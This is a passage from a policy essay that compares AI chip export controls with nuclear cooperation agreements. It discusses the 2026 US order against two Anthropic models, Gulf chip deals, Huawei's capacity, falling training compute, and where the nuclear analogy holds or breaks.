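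Suppliers still try to add conditions late. After the United States and Saudi Arabia had signed their nuclear agreement, Trump announced that it depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords. Saudi officials have avoided challenging this in public and have concentrated on getting the agreement through Congress, according to AGSI.

### The order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off access to AI models themselves. On June 12 it ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen 2026) reported that the order applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic took both models offline that day. It had released Fable widely only that week, and had limited Mythos, the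 more advanced model, to a small group because of fears about cyberattacks.

The government used export controls for this order, as it does for chips. Anthropic said the directive did not specify the security concerns behind it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary system for vetting new models. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review.

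The interruption lasted only 18 days, and the government may have had a good reason that it could not publish. But foreign customers lost access even though nobody had accused them of anything. Euronews reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) that the European Commission had warned against discriminatory controls. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* that governments more widely were looking for AI that Washington could not take away.

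The order did not affect chips abroad. A data center in Abu Dhabi could have switched to another model the same afternoon if it had the weights. This gives hosts a reason to insist on owning chips and training models themselves, the activities a supplier most wants to limit. A compute agreement could reduce that incentive by requiring notice and a reason before a cut-off. An exception for emergencies would expire after a few weeks unless the government justified it.

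### Do concessions spread?

Suppliers also weaken their own conditions. Within about a week in July 2026, the Trump administration exempted approved Emirati companies from chip license requirements and completed a nuclear agreement that left open the possibility of Saudi uranium enrichment. Both decisions rewarded a partner and gave American companies the prospect of business.

The Saudi agreement and the UAE's new export status differ in how easily others can challenge or reverse them. Congress received the Saudi agreement for review, and two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey, have called it "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race". On December 1 they expected a Senate vote within days on their resolution to block it (Zengerle, 2026, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*). The UAE's export status needed no such review, but it is easier to reverse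 than the Saudi agreement, which would run for 30 years.

The nuclear concession gives neighbors a stronger claim, because the UAE's agreement promises it equal terms. Ganapathy expects the UAE and Turkey to react if Saudi Arabia begins to enrich uranium, but doubts that the UAE would seek new terms at once. The UAE raised the question after the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which allowed Iran to keep enriching, but it has kept its ban on enrichment for more than a decade since. Even a government with a grievance may therefore decide enrichment isn't worth the trouble.

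Rivals can also use a concession to one country in their own negotiations. Trump has suggested that Iran suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years. The Arms Control Association argues that Iran will be less willing to agree if Saudi Arabia might have enrichment technology after two years. Iran has long objected to limits stricter than those on other countries without nuclear weapons.

For chips, Just Security predicted in July that Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states would seek the UAE's status. By early December, Saudi Arabia and Qatar still needed licenses, and Qatar's large allowance came with security terms. So far the concession to the UAE seems to have raised other states' expectations about the number of chips more than it has removed checks on them. But five months is a short time, and the Saudis have a new reason to complain each time a neighbor gets more.

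### Would strict terms drive hosts to China?

Supporters of looser terms argue that a host using Chinese equipment would be under no American conditions. Ganapathy suggests that Chinese interest in a nuclear partnership with Saudi Arabia may have pushed Washington to make exceptions. Saudi Arabia has asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two power reactors, so it has alternatives to American suppliers. Nuclear projects tie countries together for decades, and Ganapathy considers Atoms for Peace largely successful at keeping developing countries out of the Soviet camp.

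The argument also applies to chips, because a supplier can threaten to withhold deliveries only from a customer who still wants them. If the UAE bought all its chips from Huawei, Washington could no longer make that threat, and it would also lose its American operators and any right to reports.

But the alternative supplier may offer less than the host suggests. The Arms Control Association notes that Russia's state nuclear company prefers to sell fuel for the lifetime of its reactors, so it has a commercial reason not to help customers make their own fuel. Chinese buyers pay smugglers for Nvidia hardware, which suggests that Chinese chips are not yet an equal substitute. A Gulf host that switched to them would probably fall behind, and its American tenants would leave.

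Generous terms also do not guarantee that a host will work with only one supplier. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor in AI, recently put more money into a data center near Paris whose main customer is the French developer Mistral. The Saudi oil company Aramco has invested in a French quantum computing firm. Just Security reads these investments as a sign that Gulf states want options outside both the American and Chinese systems.

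Competition with China is a good reason to deliver many chips quickly and promise continued deliveries, but a weaker reason to give up reports and inspections, which cost a host little compared with the chips. Washington has combined a large supply with some checks in Qatar, but in the UAE it would have to reimpose most checks on a host that already had the chips.

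## Where does the nuclear analogy break?

Withholding chips puts pressure on a host only if the host needs them and cannot get enough elsewhere. Critics of the nuclear comparison doubt that both conditions will continue to hold for AI chips. They also object that the same chips serve civil and military users, that the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling, that no treaty defines a violation, and that companies own most of the assets. Some of these objections rule out only a worldwide system of control, while others would also weaken an agreement between the United States and a single host.

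### The same model has civil and military uses

A nuclear agreement can permit electricity and forbid bombs because the two need different materials. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that AI has no such dividing line. The same model on the same chips could help scientists find new drugs or help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

The line between peaceful and military nuclear technology is less sharp than Klyman and Piliero suggest. Japan reprocesses fuel for its power program, though they write that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose. Enrichment also has both peaceful and military uses, and the NPT lets a country take enriched uranium out of safeguards to fuel submarines. But nuclear negotiators can at least limit something measurable, such as the level of enrichment.

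An AI developer can adapt a permitted model for forbidden uses with little effort. Ansari notes that adapting a finished model typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used to train it. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that is less than 10²⁴ operations, which about 130 recent chips could perform in 90 days.

Hatz and her co-author suggest basing limits on dangerous abilities. Under an "if-then commitment", a developer may continue unless a test reveals an ability that the parties agreed on in advance, such as giving useful help with building a weapon. But a test can miss an ability that nobody thought to look for. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) therefore prefer to limit training computation, although it measures danger only indirectly.

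A supplier can also avoid the problem of defining military AI by limiting where the chips are and who uses them. Both governments can tell whether a chip has left Qatar even if they disagree on that definition.

AI's wide usefulness also makes controls more harmful. Nuclear power provides less than 10 percent of the world's energy, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), and a country without reactors can burn gas instead, while one without AI chips has no such alternative. Chip suppliers therefore have more leverage than uranium suppliers, but a mistaken refusal to supply chips could hurt hospitals and banks as well as weapons laboratories.

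### The computation needed keeps falling

A bomb needs roughly as much plutonium today as it did in 1945, but the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year as developers find better methods and prepare better data.

Researchers disagree about the rate. The eight-month halving that Egan cites amounts to a 2.8-fold fall each year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold. Other estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a median of about tenfold, but individual results range from 2 to 400, and the researchers consider the method "quite unreliable". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also gives tenfold as its best guess, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might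 Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 60-fold, a measure of how quickly developers can match an ability that someone else has already reached.

Tenfold a year is therefore the most reasonable current figure, but the evidence for it is weak. This is because developers often keep secret how much computation they use for training, and may tune models to do well on the tests researchers use to compare them.

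The difference between these rates matters for any rule with a fixed number in it. About 13,000 recent chips could do 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The table shows how many chips could train an equally able model in 90 days two years from now, and when 300 chips could do so. A Chinese company can rent roughly 300 chips at one foreign data center without anyone needing a license.

| Fall in one year | Basis | Chips needed after two years | Time until 300 chips are enough |
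|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3,250 | 5.4 years |
| 2.8-fold | Estimate cited by Egan | 1,600 | 3.6 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 130 | 20 months |
| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's range | 5 | 12 months |

The best guess is that the rental limit would stop preventing such a training run in about August 2028. BIS could lower the limit, but each reduction would bring more ordinary customers under the rule. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects control through computing power to become infeasible if a single consumer chip can ever train a catastrophically dangerous model.

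Defenders of compute limits accept that a fixed threshold will become outdated. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let an expert panel lower it whenever a new model matched an older one's performance using less computation. The panel could keep the threshold current, but inspectors would have to search for ever smaller clusters.

A better reply to this objection is that the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a developer with few chips can match last year's models while the leaders move ahead. This lead helps a supplier that wants to stay ahead of its rivals, but not one that fears a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen.

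Developers with few chips may also benefit less from new methods than the averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper attributes most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more in larger training runs. If so, developers that cannot run large training runs cannot get the full gain from these methods.

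However, the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and the researchers extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. Small developers can also save computation through distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of its training computation, though someone had to train the larger model first.

### Other suppliers make chips too

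Nuclear suppliers also have competitors, and safeguards have remained in place despite them. By one measure, chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Belfield reports that each type of dual-use item covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries.

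AI Frontiers replies that this concentration is temporary and that smugglers have moved advanced chips to China despite it. Belfield's figures also describe the production of new chips, which Barnett considers much easier to track than chips already sold.

#### How far Chinese chips have come

Chinese chipmakers have gained a large share of their home market. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's shipments there fell by 44 percent to 678,000, partly because of American export controls. In July, Li reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) that Chinese companies together had more than half the market, but developers still mostly trained leading models on Nvidia chips.

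These figures count chips, which differ greatly in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei is expected to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's expected output equals 23 million H100s. Huawei's share of the two companies' combined computing power would therefore be below 4 percent. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, projects that even on generous assumptions Huawei's output will fall to 2 percent of Nvidia's in 2027.

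Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to AI chips quickly. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. It expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei's next model, the Ascend 960, is due in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

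Huawei is nevertheless looking for customers abroad. Stan reported in August that the company had offered to export 2,008 Ascend chips to Egypt (*Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, 2026). The State Department responded by organizing a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Malaysia was seriously considering Huawei hardware for a $494 million government project, according to Deccan Chronicle (*Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). Wang reported that the plan involved an older Huawei chip and that Malaysia had not announced a supplier (*Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, 2026).

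#### What a host could actually buy

China could fill orders of this size, but it could not supply the Gulf as a whole. Qatar's allowance of 300,000 American chips, at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second each, would provide as much computing power as about 750,000 H100s, or 85 percent of Huawei's expected output for 2026. Chinese customers already want most of that output.

Huawei's chips are a more realistic alternative to American ones for a host that mainly wants to run models than for one that wants to train them. When a chip is generating answers, how fast it moves data to and from memory often matters more than how fast it calculates. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's B300 may offer about the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei's chip probably performs worse in practice because its software is less mature. But a host planning a small national system could still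 use an offer from Huawei to bargain for looser American terms.

Rival nuclear suppliers also share some rules, because Russia and China belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Huawei has no similar commitment to ask its customers for safeguards.

Ansari estimates that chip production will remain concentrated enough for new hardware controls until sometime between 2032 and 2036. Stricter controls might bring that date closer. Ansari cites a model in which very strict export controls encourage the rival to build its own industry, while very loose ones are easy to evade. An agreement signed now could probably rely on American chips for at least five years, which is longer than most of the chips it covers will last.

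### No treaty says what counts as a violation

IAEA inspectors look for the same violation, the diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use, in almost all of the roughly 190 countries that have joined the NPT. No treaty defines a similar violation for AI. Klyman and Piliero point out that nuclear governance was a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while AI has not yet caused mass deaths. Governments therefore have less reason to agree on which models are too dangerous, and some see falling behind as the greater danger.

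But nuclear suppliers acted before there was a treaty. The United States signed its first cooperation agreements in the 1950s, more than a decade before the NPT. Belfield notes that the IAEA's standard inspection agreement dates from the early 1970s, about thirteen years after the agency's founding. Bilateral deals and early inspections gave governments experience they later used in the treaty.

Two governments with a limited aim can define a violation for themselves. The United States and Qatar, for example, could forbid the resale of chips without agreeing on the dangers of advanced AI. They would need exact wording, because a ban on "harmful AI" would invite the kind of argument India made when it called its 1974 nuclear test peaceful.

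The lack of a treaty still makes a bilateral agreement harder to enforce. Other countries have no duty to refuse smuggled chips or to punish a host that breaks the agreement, and no body like the IAEA's board can refer violations to the Security Council. The supplier has to rely on its own leverage and whatever help its allies choose to give.

### Companies own most of the assets

Governments built the first reactors and bombs, but companies lead AI development. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments produced two. AI Frontiers adds that companies have a commercial reason to make their models widely available, so they may resist limits that a government laboratory would accept.

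Private ownership does not prevent inspection, since the IAEA already inspects privately owned reactors in countries such as Japan. Few companies matter at the top of the chip supply chain, and Belfield thinks a useful chip register could start with reports from six: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The register would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips the world produces.

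Klyman and Piliero suggest a way to hold governments responsible. Under the Outer Space Treaty, a country is responsible for what its companies do in space, which gives it a reason to supervise them. A host country could accept the same responsibility for the data centers on its territory.

The objection is especially weak in the Gulf, because G42, Humain and QAI all have close ties to their governments. Private interests may cause more trouble on the supplier's side. Nvidia and the American cloud companies earn money from exports that safeguards could delay, and they have a lot of influence in Washington.

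### What the comparison is good for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One group covers the early years, when scientists and governments first tried to control nuclear technology. Another covers security and strategy, including whether rival powers could deter each other from racing to build superintelligence. A third proposes international institutions and agreements, often modeled on the IAEA. The newest group covers domestic safety and borrows from the rules for licensing nuclear plants and paying for accidents.

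Hatz found that most works on an "IAEA for AI" stress the limits of the IAEA as a model, and that many reject copying any single institution. Hatz still concludes that the comparison is useful, because much of its value does not depend on a close likeness. Researchers use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn from failures, and to show that governments have seriously considered very ambitious plans.

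Writers have drawn two lessons from the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear work. According to one of the works that Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. That work's author concludes that rivals will not accept an AI arrangement that locks in one country's lead. Others cite the plan as evidence that a crisis can make radical proposals politically possible for a few years.

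This defense of the analogy sets an easy test, because Hatz counts a comparison as useful even if it shows that an IAEA for AI would fail. Copying a clause from a 123 agreement requires a much closer similarity, because the clause has to work for chips. The review also left out works that discussed the analogy without closely examining a nuclear case or theory, so it cannot show how often the analogy misleads people.

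#### Critics and defenders have different aims in mind

AI Frontiers proposes replacing the nuclear model with work through standards bodies, citing the agencies that coordinate civil aviation and telecommunications. Klyman and Piliero mainly propose limits on what governments do with AI. They cite the 2015 pledge by Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, and a Cold War agreement that restrained American and Soviet ships at sea. Both approaches could be useful, but neither would let the United States check whether its chips were still in Abu Dhabi.

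The critics also disagree about how easily chips can be controlled. AI Frontiers argues that AI has no input as easy to restrict as plutonium or enriched uranium. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can control access to the computing power needed for leading models, but consider the spread of finished models the real problem.

Defenders of the comparison disagree just as much about what controls should achieve. Al Ramiah and colleagues want governments to be able to halt large training runs everywhere. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) has the narrower aim of keeping AI chips and dangerous capabilities away from rogue actors, much as the NPT united rival powers to keep fissile material from terrorists. Belfield would limit exports to countries with certified AI regulations. A hosting agreement requires less than any of these proposals because it covers only what one supplier sells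 to one customer.

AI Frontiers also argues that a country either has a bomb or does not, while the value of AI increases gradually with its quality. This difference, which the essay treats as a weakness of the comparison, makes imperfect safeguards more worthwhile for AI chips than for nuclear material. Inspectors have failed if they miss enough plutonium for one bomb, but preventing nine-tenths of chip smuggling prevents much of the harm, unless a small cluster is enough to cause a catastrophe.

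Delay is valuable because it gives time to prepare. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls give a country "a window of time" before competitors catch up, and says the important question is how to use it. For example, software companies with early access to a powerful model could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable one. Nuclear safeguards also work by giving other governments time to respond.

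### Which objections also apply to a hosting agreement?

| Difference from the nuclear case | Effect on a worldwide regime | Effect on an agreement with one host |
|---|---|---|
| No line between civil and military use | Members must agree on which models or uses to forbid | Defeats most limits on use, but not limits on location or customers |
| Falling computation | Controls must eventually reach very small clusters | Defeats a fixed training threshold, but inspectors can still count chips |
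| Substitute chips | Fails unless China takes part | Weakens the supplier's leverage as Chinese output grows |
| No treaty or shared norm | Fails until the major powers agree on a violation | Requires exact definitions and leaves enforcement to the supplier |
| Private ownership | Makes supervision harder | Has little effect, since export law already binds suppliers |

A worldwide regime is not possible today because there is no treaty and China has its own chip industry. Both China and the United States would have to accept limits and inspections at home. Even if they agreed, the regime could become unworkable within years as the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls, unless governments also restricted research into better training methods, as Barnett expects they would have to.

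An agreement with one host can survive without Chinese consent or a shared theory of AI risk. The host could not guarantee that nobody in the country will ever train or misuse a dangerous model, because no clear line separates civilian from military AI and the computation needed to train such a model is falling, but it could still promise to keep listed chips in place and listed customers away from them.

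That narrower promise would still be affected as the computation needed for a given AI capability falls, because a diverted chip can do more each year. If losing 1,000 chips is tolerable today, the equivalent loss a year from now would be 100 chips, by Epoch AI's best guess. An inspector would then have to check about ten times as many chips to have the same chance of detecting the loss.
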